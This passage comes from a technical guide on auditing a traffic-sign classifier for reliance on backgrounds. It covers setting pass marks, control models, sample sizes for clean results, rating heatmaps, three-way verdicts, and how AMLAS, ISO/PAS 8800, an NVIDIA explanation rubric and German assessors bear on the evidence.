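Signs with conflicting features become useful tests here. A roadworks symbol on a blue disc has no correct class, but the correct concept values are still "blue", "round" and "construction site". An octagon with the digits 50 is also a fair test of whether the shape output depends on the letters STOP.

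Rounded concepts also make strict exclusion achievable. An ordinary network's scores almost always change at least slightly when the background changes, but a concept model with rounding and no bypass gives identical class scores whenever the rounded concept vector stays the same. However, rounding can hide a near miss. If a row of trees lowers the probability of "construction site" from 0.95 to 0.55, the class scores don't change, although a little rain on the same sign might be enough to change the classification to "yield". The tester should therefore record the concept probabilities before rounding.

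## Setting the pass mark and reaching a verdict

A result such as a background share of 26% or seven lost decisions in 200 can be judged a pass or a fail only against a pass mark. The tester should set that mark before running the test, because someone who already knows that the network scored 26% is likely to find plausible reasons for a limit of 30%.

### What to fix before the test

A pass mark means little on its own, since a different measure or set of images can change the verdict. The tester has to fix all of the following choices in advance and write down the reason for each. The examples are illustrative.

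| Choice | Example for the sign requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the requirement | Exclusion for the background, necessity for the features that the feature table lists as indispensable | A correct classifier can meet both |
| Image population | Daylight photographs of German signs, cropped by the car's own detector | The classifier will receive crops like these |
| Measure | Share of signs whose predicted class changes on at least one of ten new backgrounds | It counts wrong decisions, which engineers can link to harm |
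| Pass mark | Below 5%, with 95% confidence | Derived from the hazard, as shown below |
| Sample | 200 different physical signs per class, chosen at random | Large enough to tolerate a few violations |
| Rule for combining classes | Every class must pass | A shortcut often affects only one class |

Naming a formula is not enough to specify a heatmap measure. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, compared heatmaps with the known location of an object in artificial shapes and in brain and chest scans. They varied the form of the mask (filled region, outline, bounding box or point) and computed each measure both on the full heatmap and on its strongest pixels only. Switching between the full heatmap and its strongest pixels changed which form of mask suited the heatmaps best for three of the four explanation methods in the chest scans, and for one of the four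 in the flat artificial shapes. The background share, which they call the background energy ratio, was moderately sensitive to the cut-off for "strongest". A tester who uses a cut-off should therefore report the result at several values, as Karagoz and colleagues recommend.

The plan also has to cover images that produce no usable result. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps for a network that detects AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews. One version of Grad-CAM produced a blank heatmap for 7 of 200 images. The background share of a blank heatmap is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero, and a tester who drops such images without reporting it may be dropping the difficult ones. Kuturin and colleagues scored every method twice, once without the unusable heatmaps and once counting each as zero. They had fixed that value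 in code before any run.

### Expert judgement

The 90% accuracy mark that Alagarswamy and colleagues used as an example was a judgement of this kind. Experts know which confusions are dangerous and which errors the rest of the assistant would catch. They can use that knowledge to justify a rough mark for each class, stricter for some than for others.

Expert judgement can't justify an exact figure, because nobody can tell 90% from 88% by experience. One way to find out how precise that judgement is is to ask several experts separately, before any results exist, and publish the range of their answers. If the answers range from 1% to 10%, a mark of 5% is a compromise, and the plan should describe it as one.

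### The scores of control models

A tester can also set the pass mark between the scores of networks trained to meet the requirement and those of networks trained to break it. Suppose five networks trained to meet it have background shares of 14% to 18%, and five trained to break it have shares of 50% to 58%. Any limit between 18% and 50% separates the two groups, but a limit near 18% is safer because networks that rely moderately on the background could pass one near 50%.

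If the limit is exactly the highest score among the five compliant controls, an audited network that is just as compliant will exceed it one time in six, because it is equally likely to have any rank among the six networks. With 19 compliant controls, the chance falls to one in 20. Training 19 copies of a ResNet-18 on small crops is feasible.

Control networks are a good source for a heatmap limit because sign area, which differs between discs and triangles, and centred cropping affect the controls' heatmap shares as much as the audited network's. A limit taken from the controls on the same images and masks therefore already allows for both effects. But a pass shows only that the network scores like one trained to comply, not that it is safe enough. The result also depends on how the engineers built the controls.

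A fixed pass mark, with no comparison against trivial controls, can approve a heatmap that doesn't depend on the network. Kuturin and colleagues accepted a heatmap method only if its advantage over the best trivial control was above zero with 95% confidence. Their controls were random noise, a central blob and an edge map of the image, none of which uses the network. In the pointing game, the edge map scored 65%, more than any explanation method that produced a map for all 200 images, so it would have passed a fixed mark of 60%.

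### Human performance on the same images

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, derive requirements from what people tolerate. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the network's either. Their method has four steps:

1. Apply an alteration such as artificial frost to photographs in many strengths. Measure the visible change in each on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all visual information lost), using an established formula for perceived image quality.
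2. Show people the original and altered images for 200 milliseconds each and ask whether there is a car. Nobody sees the same photograph twice.
3. Sort the images by visible change and find the point at which people's performance drops by a statistically significant amount.
4. Require the network to do as well on images altered up to that point as on the originals.

About 2,000 people took part. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each of eight alterations, and collected five answers per image. On images altered with frost, people maintained their accuracy up to a visible change of 0.84. They maintained their consistency, meaning they gave the same answer before and after the alteration, up to 0.91.

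The researchers then tested 13 networks, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the rule allows no tolerance. It adds 1.645 standard deviations to the fall in accuracy and requires the total to be zero or less, so even a network that did exactly as well on altered images as on originals would almost always fail. For a ResNet-50 and images with added noise, accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61, which gives a total of 1.45 points. The ResNet-50 would have passed with a tolerance of 2 points.

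This source has an attractive rationale. A driver can read a frosted sign, so it is fair to expect an assistant to read it too. However, the 200 milliseconds, the use of average participants and the size of a "significant" drop are all choices. The thresholds also depend on the images. For frost, the accuracy threshold was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on the small, blurry CIFAR-10 images, so traffic-sign crops would need their own experiment.

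Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) turned the comparison into an index in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, a larger follow-up with 7,718 participants and 14 alterations. They plot performance against visible change for people and for the network, then divide the area between the curves where people do better by the whole area under the human curve. The index is 1 minus this fraction. It reaches 1 only if the network is at least as good as people at every strength of alteration, so doing better on mild frost can't make up for doing worse on heavy frost. No network matched people over the whole range.

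Shen and colleagues note that their scale of visible change covers only pixel-level alterations such as noise and blur, so it does not cover new outlines. For the sign requirement, a tester could skip the scale and show people the edited signs directly. If people still answer "50" for 99.5% of signs with a new background, the network's pass mark becomes 99.5%. People would probably make almost no errors on this task, so the pass mark for exclusion would be very strict.

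### The hazard

The remaining source starts from the harm and works backwards. Let *q* be the share of signs in traffic that stand in front of a background unusual for their class, and *v* the share of signs whose class changes in the edit test. The background then causes a wrong answer for a share of roughly *q* × *v* of all signs. If the safety engineers accept one such error in 1,000 signs, and 2% of signs have an unusual background, then

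*v* ≤ 0.001 / 0.02 = 5%.

The estimate is cautious because the edit test counts a sign if any of ten backgrounds changes its class, whereas a real sign has only one background. The engineers can repeat the calculation with a smaller error budget for classes where a mistake is more dangerous.

This is the only one of the four sources that connects the pass mark to harm. Its inputs are estimates, though, and if unusual backgrounds are twice as common as assumed, the mark should be half as high. It also works only for measures that count wrong decisions. A limit for heatmaps has to come from control models, because nobody knows how many wrong speed limits result from a background share of 30%.

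### How many images

If the true violation rate is *v*, then *n* independent images all come out clean with probability (1 − *v*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability equals 5%. Any higher rate would produce a clean sample even less often. For 60 images:

(1 − *v*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *v* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

Even if all 60 of the audit's heatmaps for a class were clean and independent, up to one image in 20 could still violate the requirement. Medical researchers have the same problem when a small trial shows no side effects. A common shortcut for finding the upper limit at 95% confidence is to divide 3 by the number of patients. Here, dividing 3 by the 60 heatmaps gives 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* presents a formula that also works at other confidence levels.

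To find the sample size for a chosen limit, the tester solves for *n*. For a limit of 1%, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 clean images.

A tester who checks many classes may need a higher confidence level for each one. Suppose the tester clears each of the 43 GTSRB classes separately, and the true rate in every class is just at the limit. Each class then has a 5% chance of being cleared wrongly, and the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 1 − 0.95⁴³, or 89%. To keep this below 5%, the tester divides the 5% by 43, which allows each class a 0.116% chance of being cleared wrongly. The sample size becomes ln 0.00116 / ln 0.99 = 672.3, so the tester needs 673 images per class, or 28,939 in total.

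| Limit on the violation rate | Clean images for one class | Clean images per class, 95% confidence over 43 classes together |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 132 |
| 1% | 299 | 673 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,754 |

The larger numbers from the correction are needed only when the tester makes a separate claim about each class, for example by releasing the assistant for 40 classes and holding back three. If the tester gives a single verdict on the whole network and passes it only when every class is clean, 299 images per class are enough for the 1% limit. A wrong pass would require a class that exceeds the limit to come out clean, which has a probability below 5% however many other classes there are.

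Even 299 is beyond the GTSRB test set, whose 12,630 photographs average 294 per class.

### Repeated signs and pooled classes

All of these figures apply only to independent images, and frames of the same physical sign are not independent. If the network ignores the trees behind a sign in one frame, it will probably ignore them in the next frame too, so the second frame adds little information. With *m* frames of each sign and a correlation *ρ* between the results for frames of the same sign, *n* images give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones.

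Suppose a test uses 300 photographs of 30 signs, ten of each, and finds no violations. If results for the same sign are uncorrelated, the upper bound on the violation rate is 1.0%. With a correlation of 0.5, the photographs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises to 5.3%. With perfect correlation, they are equivalent to 30, and the bound is 9.5%. The correlation can't be estimated from a sample without violations, because all its results are the same. The safe rule is therefore to count physical signs instead of photographs.

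Backgrounds can repeat as well. If the tester pastes all 200 signs onto the same ten photographs, one odd photograph can affect all 200 results, so each sign should get its own random selection of photographs. The 368 edited images in Kuturin and colleagues' study used only 217 different background scenes. When they calculated their confidence intervals from scenes instead of images, the intervals became 5% to 64% wider.

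Pooling the classes causes a different error. Suppose the 43 classes have equally many images, and a network breaks the requirement on every wild-animals sign but on no other sign. The pooled violation rate is then 1/43, or 2.3%. A pooled limit of 5% would pass this network, and even one that breaks the requirement on every sign in two classes. If the number of images per class matched how often each sign appears on real roads, rare signs would count for even less.

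### Judging heatmaps by eye

A mask misses some violations, such as importance assigned to a sticker on the sign itself, so human inspection of the heatmaps is still useful. The inspectors' judgement can count as a measurement if the tester sets up the inspection as one.

The raters need a written criterion, which could be modelled on the one in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025). That study widens the mask of the relevant brain region by 2 cm, then counts importance outside the widened mask as a false positive if it exceeds the 99th percentile of the values inside. The margin is based on an earlier finding that image regions further out contain effectively no information about the answer. For raters, the criterion could read: "Flag the heatmap if any patch outside the sign, beyond a margin of one tenth of its width, is as red as the reddest patch on the sign." The tester should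 also use the same colour scale for every heatmap, since software often rescales each one so that its highest value is red, however small that value is.

At least two people should rate every heatmap without consulting each other. Raw agreement between them is misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 200 heatmaps, and four of these are the same. They agree on 188 heatmaps, or 94%. But two people who each flagged 5% at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

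*κ* = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Of the 16 heatmaps that at least one rater flagged, the raters agreed on only four, so the criterion is probably too vague. The tester should check for this in a trial round on other images and revise the wording before the real test.

The raters also shouldn't know which network a heatmap comes from. The easiest way to ensure this is to mix the audited network's heatmaps with those of the control models in random order. This also tests the raters. If they flag only half of the heatmaps from violating controls, a clean result for the audited network is weak evidence that it meets the requirement. Warning raters to look out for shortcuts doesn't replace this check. In the 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, people who used heatmaps did not reject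 networks with planted shortcuts even after such a warning.

### A complete criterion for the sign requirement

The criterion below combines these choices, using illustrative thresholds. It applies exclusion to the predicted class rather than to the scores, because almost no ordinary network keeps its scores exactly constant. It uses only signs that the network classifies correctly before the edit.

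**Part 1: the background is excluded.**

- The tester pastes 200 different physical signs per class onto ten new backgrounds each. A sign counts as a violation if its class changes on any of them. Each class may have at most four violations.
- The network's background share, averaged over all classes, must not exceed the highest share among 19 compliant controls on the same images.

**Part 2 tests whether each feature is active where the feature table requires it.** In the 39 classes that a network can't identify without the symbol, the tester replaces the symbol with that of another class of the same shape and colour. For yield and "no vehicles", the tester changes the shape, which turns each sign into the other. A sign counts as a violation if the network doesn't give the new sign's class. The limit is again four violations in 200.

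**In Part 3, the test must distinguish violating control models from compliant ones.** Five violating controls have learned to answer "50" when a planted square is in the background. When the new backgrounds contain the square, every violating control must have at least 16 violations in 200 signs of other classes, and every compliant control must have fewer than 16. On 50 km/h signs with the square, every violating control must have a higher background share than every compliant one.

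The limits of 4 and 16 violations come from the 5% mark. If the true violation rate is 5%, a sample of 200 signs has 4 or fewer violations in 2.6% of cases and 16 or more in 4.4% of cases. A class with 4 or fewer is therefore very probably below the mark, and a class with 16 or more is very probably above it. If a class has 5 to 15 violations, the sample is too small to decide.

Here are invented results for one network:

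| Part | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, edits | 0 to 3 violations in 42 classes, 23 for wild animals | Fail |
| 1, heatmaps | Background share 17%, compliant controls 12% to 18% | Pass |
| 2 | 0 to 4 violations in every class tested | Pass |
| 3 | All five violating controls detected, no false alarm among the 19 compliant ones | Pass |

The network passes Part 2, so it uses the symbols wherever it has to. It fails Part 1 because it also uses the background of the wild-animals sign. Both results can occur for the same class, for instance if the network recognises a sharp deer against any background but a blurred one only in front of trees.

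Neither the heatmaps nor a pooled count would have revealed this. The average background share in the heatmaps is within the range of the compliant controls because one class in 43 barely affects it. If the other 42 classes had 40 violations in total, the pooled rate would be 63 in 8,600, or 0.7%.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

The 2023 audit allowed only two verdicts, pass and fail. ETSI's *Testing, Interoperability and Technical Quality*, from the European telecommunications standards body, defines a test verdict for interoperability tests as "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". The sign criterion needs all three:

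- **Pass:** the results meet all three parts.
- **Fail:** the results meet Part 3, and at least one class has 16 or more violations in Part 1 or Part 2.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else. This includes a class with 5 to 15 violations, a background share above the limit when the edits found nothing, and any result at all if the test didn't tell the controls apart.

A high background share alone doesn't lead to a fail, because a network that relies on the sign's outline can have one too.

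An inconclusive verdict is a finding about the test. For example, Kuturin and colleagues' first network classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no heatmap method beat a random map on it. On a better network, 12 of 17 methods did. The first network had hardly reacted to the images, but its result could have been mistaken for proof that the methods were useless.

An undecided verdict will also be common. A network with a true violation rate of 1% in every class, a fifth of the 5% mark, has only a 10% chance of staying at four or fewer violations in all 43 classes. The plan should therefore include a second sample. Each undecided class could get 200 more signs and pass if it has at most 11 violations in the total of 400. Even with two chances, a class with a true violation rate of 5% has less than a 5% probability of passing.

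Such repeats need a limit. If a network right at the mark has a 5% chance of passing each time, ten attempts raise its chance of passing at least once to about 40%. If the verdict is still undecided after the planned samples, the network doesn't pass, and the carmaker has to treat the requirement as unproven.

A fail should stop the release of that version and start a search for the cause. The tester looks at the 23 wild-animals signs and checks their control edits. If only two of them change class when one woodland background replaces another, the cutting and pasting did not cause the failure. The engineers can then collect images of wild-animals signs in towns and on open fields, add them to the training data and retrain the network.

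The tester then repeats the whole test, because retraining changes the network's behaviour on every class. The repeat uses new signs, because the old ones influenced the repair. If the requirement itself turns out to be wrong, the engineers may change it, but they have to justify the change without referring to the failed network's score and keep the failed result on record.

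## What safety standards ask of the evidence

The result of the sign test goes into the safety case for the driver assistant. Its argument starts from the harm a misread sign could cause and works down, claim by claim, to the tests on the network. The engineers must decide which claim the sign test supports, and the standards for road vehicles leave them some choice.

### Six stages from hazard to test

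*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build such an argument for a learned component. It is mainly for components that, like a sign classifier, learn from labelled examples before release. The work has six stages that run alongside development, and at the end of each, the engineers fill in a template for one part of the argument. The last column below applies the stages to the sign requirement.

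| AMLAS stage | What the engineers produce | For the sign requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, whatever technology it uses | A limit on how often the classifier may misread a sign |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements that developers can train and test against | The feature requirement, the feature table and the pass mark |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements and checked datasets | Photographs of each sign against several kinds of background |
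| 4. Model learning | A trained model and a first round of tests | The classifier and its control models |
| 5. Verification | Test results on separate data | The edit tests, background shares and verdict |
| 6. Deployment | The component running inside the system, with tests | A repeat on crops from the car's own detector |

The feature requirement belongs in Stage 2 because Stage 1 requirements must make sense for any technology, and a requirement about what a decision depends on matters mainly for a learned classifier. Stage 1 also takes the rest of the system into account. If a digital map also supplies the speed limit, the engineers can demand less of the classifier. They can also demand less if the driver checks the display, although Hawkins and colleagues mention automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

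The acceptable level of risk also needs a basis. Hawkins and colleagues list comparison with an existing system, published standards, and the views of experts and other stakeholders as possible bases. An error budget of one misread sign in 1,000, like the one used earlier to derive a pass mark, would need such a basis.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. A requirement about the reasons for a decision concerns neither, so it fits Stage 2 awkwardly. Most of the sign requirement can be reworded to fit. Exclusion becomes a robustness requirement that the predicted class stay the same when the background changes. Necessity of the symbol becomes a performance requirement that the model assign the new class to a sign whose digits have been edited. The edit tests measure both.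 The background share of a heatmap cannot be reworded this way, so it can support the argument only indirectly.

If a test fails, the engineers return to an earlier stage, such as Stage 3 if the wild-animals photographs all contain trees. This process produces a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, counts 34 pieces of evidence in the AMLAS process. The sign test would contribute to a few of them.

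### What the ISO documents add

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, mainly covers malfunctions. A classifier that relies on a shortcut has no malfunction in the usual sense, since the hardware works and the network computes exactly what it learned. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It involves identifying functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in what the system can do, and the triggering conditions that expose them. If a network relies on trees to recognise the wild-animals sign, that reliance is the insufficiency, and a concrete wall behind the sign is a triggering condition.

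ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI in production vehicles. It describes how a triggering condition activates an insufficiency, causing an error in the AI component that can then spread through the system. It leaves vehicle-level hazard analysis to the older standards.

ISO/PAS 8800 also describes "safety-related properties" that engineers can use to argue that an AI system is safe. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) lists explainability as one of them, citing Annex D of the standard. A carmaker can use the annex as some support for an explainability test, but it is only about two pages long and is informative, which means that it gives guidance and imposes no requirements.

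The binding clauses are more useful. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, summarises them for the British Standards Institution (which shares its initials with the German BSI). Three of them bear on the sign test:

- Verification has to provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A shortcut is an unintended property, so this is the natural place for the test.
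- Every test case for an AI component needs pass/fail criteria. The 2023 audit's inspection of heatmaps for Requirement 33 had none.
- Each refined safety requirement must trace either to a requirement, assumption or critical scenario from outside, or to a possible cause of an insufficiency. A feature requirement qualifies as the latter because it addresses shortcuts.

Engineers must also report any part of the input space where the component falls short. If the network fails only on wild-animal signs, the safety engineers for the whole vehicle need to know, so that they can switch off that class or find another safeguard.

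These clauses may change. ISO has listed the document as "to be revised" since February 2026, and in the same entry it lists two follow-up projects as abandoned.

### A traffic-sign detector worked through

Hawkins, the lead author of AMLAS, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a component that finds and classifies signs for an automated vehicle. For stop signs, the chain runs as follows:

1. A safety analysis of the vehicle sets how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles.
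2. From this, the frame rate and the braking distance, the engineers derive a requirement for the component. It must detect a stop sign in the correct place in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of one.
3. They turn this into a requirement on the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes drawn around signs.
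4. The model must keep that score over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obscured signs and damaged signs.
5. In verification, the chosen model keeps the score up to a haze strength of 0.5.

Nothing in this chain restricts what the decision depends on. The simplest repair is to add a line to step 4 for the surroundings, such as town, wood, open field and wall. These four kinds would raise the number of combinations on paper from 1,728 to 6,912, and one of Hawkins's data requirements is to have samples of every viable combination of the listed conditions. Edit tests take less work because they change the background of photographs the tester already has.

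The use case also shows how a sensible data requirement can fail to prevent a shortcut. The training data, German photographs in 43 classes, contain too few examples of warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so the engineers merge those classes to balance the numbers. If all the merged photographs contain trees, the network could still use the trees as a shortcut, even though the class is balanced.

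### Which kind of explanation?

Requirement 33 says that the model's decisions "shall be explained", which a heatmap, a decision rule or a list of training images could all claim to do. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, offer a vocabulary for being more specific. They sort explanations along three dimensions:

- **Source.** An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision. A post-hoc rationalisation comes from outside it, for example from watching inputs and outputs.
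- **Depth.** An attribute explanation covers how the model used the features of the input. It may only identify the features ("attribute identity") or also show how they affected the decision ("attribute use"). A model explanation goes further back, to the training data that made the model behave this way.
- **Scope.** A justification concerns particular decisions, while a teaching explanation concerns the model's behaviour more generally.

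They class saliency maps, which include Grad-CAM heatmaps, as attribute identity. The other entries in this table come from applying their definitions to the sign tests.

| Evidence | Source | Depth | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmap of one photograph | Partly introspective | Attribute identity | Justification |
| Edit test over a whole class | Post-hoc | Attribute use | Teaching |
| Concept model's rule from concepts to class | Introspective | Attribute use | Both |
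| Tracing a failure to the training photographs | Post-hoc | Model | Either |

A requirement could then be worded: "For each class, the evidence shall show how the predicted class changes with the background and with the symbol (attribute use, teaching)." The supplier would know before the audit that a heatmap would not be enough.

Sheh and Monteath set a stricter requirement for compliance and for investigations, including those involving self-driving cars. They want introspective explanations that also extend to the training data. (The passage swaps the labels Depth and Scope, but the meaning is clear.) Taken literally, this would rule out almost any ordinary deep network. They worry that nobody can tell where a post-hoc explanation departs from the model's real behaviour without probing the model. An edit test does this probing, so it seems acceptable for the sign requirement even though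 its source is post-hoc. The paper dates from 2018, so it doesn't consider later work on testing explanations.

### The NVIDIA rubric

Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA examine which explanation methods could supply the evidence that safety standards require. In their opening example, an engineer needs the causal chain in ISO/PAS 8800 from triggering condition to error. SHAP, the most common method in a survey of 84 papers on explaining automated driving, gives a ranked list of features. Even a good list doesn't show how causes lead to effects. They call this mismatch the evidence-type gap.

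One study derived 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, and distributed them across seven stages of a system's life. It then scored six classes of method on every criterion, considering only whether the type of output each class produces could meet it.

| Method | What it outputs | Satisfies | Partly | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | A graph of causes and effects, with the size of each effect | 16 | 3 | 0 |
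| Causal tracing | A path from an outcome back to its causes | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A changed input that would have changed the output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | A ranked list of features | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | Reasons in words, which a driving model produces with its action | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | A heatmap | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Criterion H1, for example, requires "a directed causal path from input condition to hazardous behaviour". A structural causal model satisfies it because its graph consists of directed links. SHAP fails the criterion, and a counterfactual explanation gets a partial score because it implies one such path at a time without guaranteeing the direction.

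To compare methods at a stage, Priyadershi and colleagues gave 2 points for "satisfies", 1 for "partly" and 0 for "fails". They calculated the lead of the causal methods by taking the better score of the two (structural causal models and causal tracing), subtracting the best score of the other four methods and dividing by the maximum score. At hazard identification, the structural causal model scored 8 out of 8 and the best of the other four, counterfactual explanation, scored 3, so the lead was (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. They called causal methods necessary wherever the lead was at least 30%.

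| Stage | Criteria | Lead of causal methods | Question about the sign classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% | Can an unusual background lead to a dangerous display? |
| Safety requirements | 2 | None | What must the decision depend on? |
| Data management | 3 | 50% | Which backgrounds are missing for which signs? |
| Model development | 1 | None | Which candidate network should the engineers keep? |
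| Verification | 2 | None | Does the network meet the feature requirement? |
| Runtime monitoring | 3 | None | Is the current image abnormal? |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% | Why did this car display 120 instead of 20? |

The three verdicts would be the same with any threshold up to 50% instead of 30%, or with any single score lowered by one step.

### What the rubric means for the sign requirement

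Grad-CAM is admissible only at verification. On this reading, the 2023 auditors chose a method that at least produces the right type of output for that stage. But Priyadershi and colleagues derived their criteria from general standards, and a feature requirement is more demanding. A heatmap can't show whether a new background would change the decision, because that is a question about intervention. The carmaker therefore needs edit tests at verification too, although the rubric doesn't require a causal method there.

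The rubric has no row for edit tests. The closest entry is the counterfactual explanation, which shows one changed input. An edit test over 200 signs also measures the size of an effect while holding the rest of the image fixed, so it should satisfy two of the hazard-identification criteria, a quantified effect and control of confounding. It would only partly satisfy H1, because it traces the effect no further than the predicted class. The engineers would still have to show how a wrong class leads to a wrong display or speed.

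Engineers can use the same technique to investigate an incident from a single image. They can take the frame in which the car read 20 as 120 and make two copies, one with a different background and one with cleaned digits. If cleaning the digits corrects the reading but changing the background doesn't, the background was probably not the cause.

The verdict on data management is less convincing for signs. Finding out that every photograph of the wild-animals sign contains trees requires someone to label the backgrounds and count how often each appears with each sign, but it doesn't require a causal model. A causal method would help to establish which missing combinations of sign and background affect the network.

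### Limits of the rubric

Where a standard calls for an analysis of causes and effects, Priyadershi and colleagues take it to mean the effects of interventions in the strict statistical sense. An engineer could also read it as a well-reasoned account of what went wrong, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. Their classification of SHAP as purely associational is also debatable, because on images it works by intervention. However it is classified, SHAP fails on H1 because a ranking doesn't show the direction of an effect.

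The scores also don't measure correctness, so a causal graph with all its arrows wrong would still satisfy H1. The paper acknowledges this, and its own trial shows why it matters. The team used one NVIDIA driving model and 1,996 clips of real driving, each with 39 altered versions covering seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog and darkness. In the structural causal model, only three of the seven had a path to the car's trajectory, or four with a looser statistical threshold. When the team tried to diagnose the cause of a failure from its later effects, it was right in 30.4% of cases, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common cause.

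A plain comparison of the clean and altered clips detected an effect for all seven disturbances. Priyadershi and colleagues call this comparison a correlational screen, but it is much closer to an edit test because the altered clips are edited copies of the clean ones. This is a good reason for a tester to choose paired edits over a fitted causal graph.

The trial covered three of the six methods. Grad-CAM could not run on this driving model, so the researchers judged its 14 failures by reasoning alone. They also did all the scoring themselves, but they plan to bring in outside raters and have promised to downgrade any verdict the raters contest.

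### Assessors and the law

German assessors have been cautious about explanations as audit evidence for years. In 2022, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* proposed a matrix that rates, from 0 to 10, how ready each aspect of an AI system is for certification. Traceability and risk management scored highest. Interpretability was among the aspects that needed the most work, along with security, safety and robustness. The white paper stressed that the ratings were rough estimates based on experience.

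By January 2025, BSI was more critical of explanation methods. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) describes them as useful for research and for improving models, but calls their secure and reliable use in assessment procedures "questionable". The criticism concerns post-hoc explanations, the type that BSI staff had helped to test in the 2023 audit. An audit is adversarial in that the supplier wants to pass while the assessor wants the truth. Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, likewise warn that attacks on explanation methods have raised doubts about the methods' security and reliability. Some of them work at TÜV Informationstechnik, another partner in the audit.

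An assessor can reduce this risk by running the edit tests themselves, on the final network and with backgrounds the supplier has never seen. The assessor then judges the network by its answers, so a network that changes its answer when the trees are removed fails even if its heatmap has been manipulated.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality and robustness (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing High-Risk Systems*). Article 2 exempts AI in vehicles under EU type-approval law from nearly all of these duties, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The new start dates for the high-risk duties are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026), but their start does not by itself oblige a carmaker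 to test a sign classifier for shortcuts.
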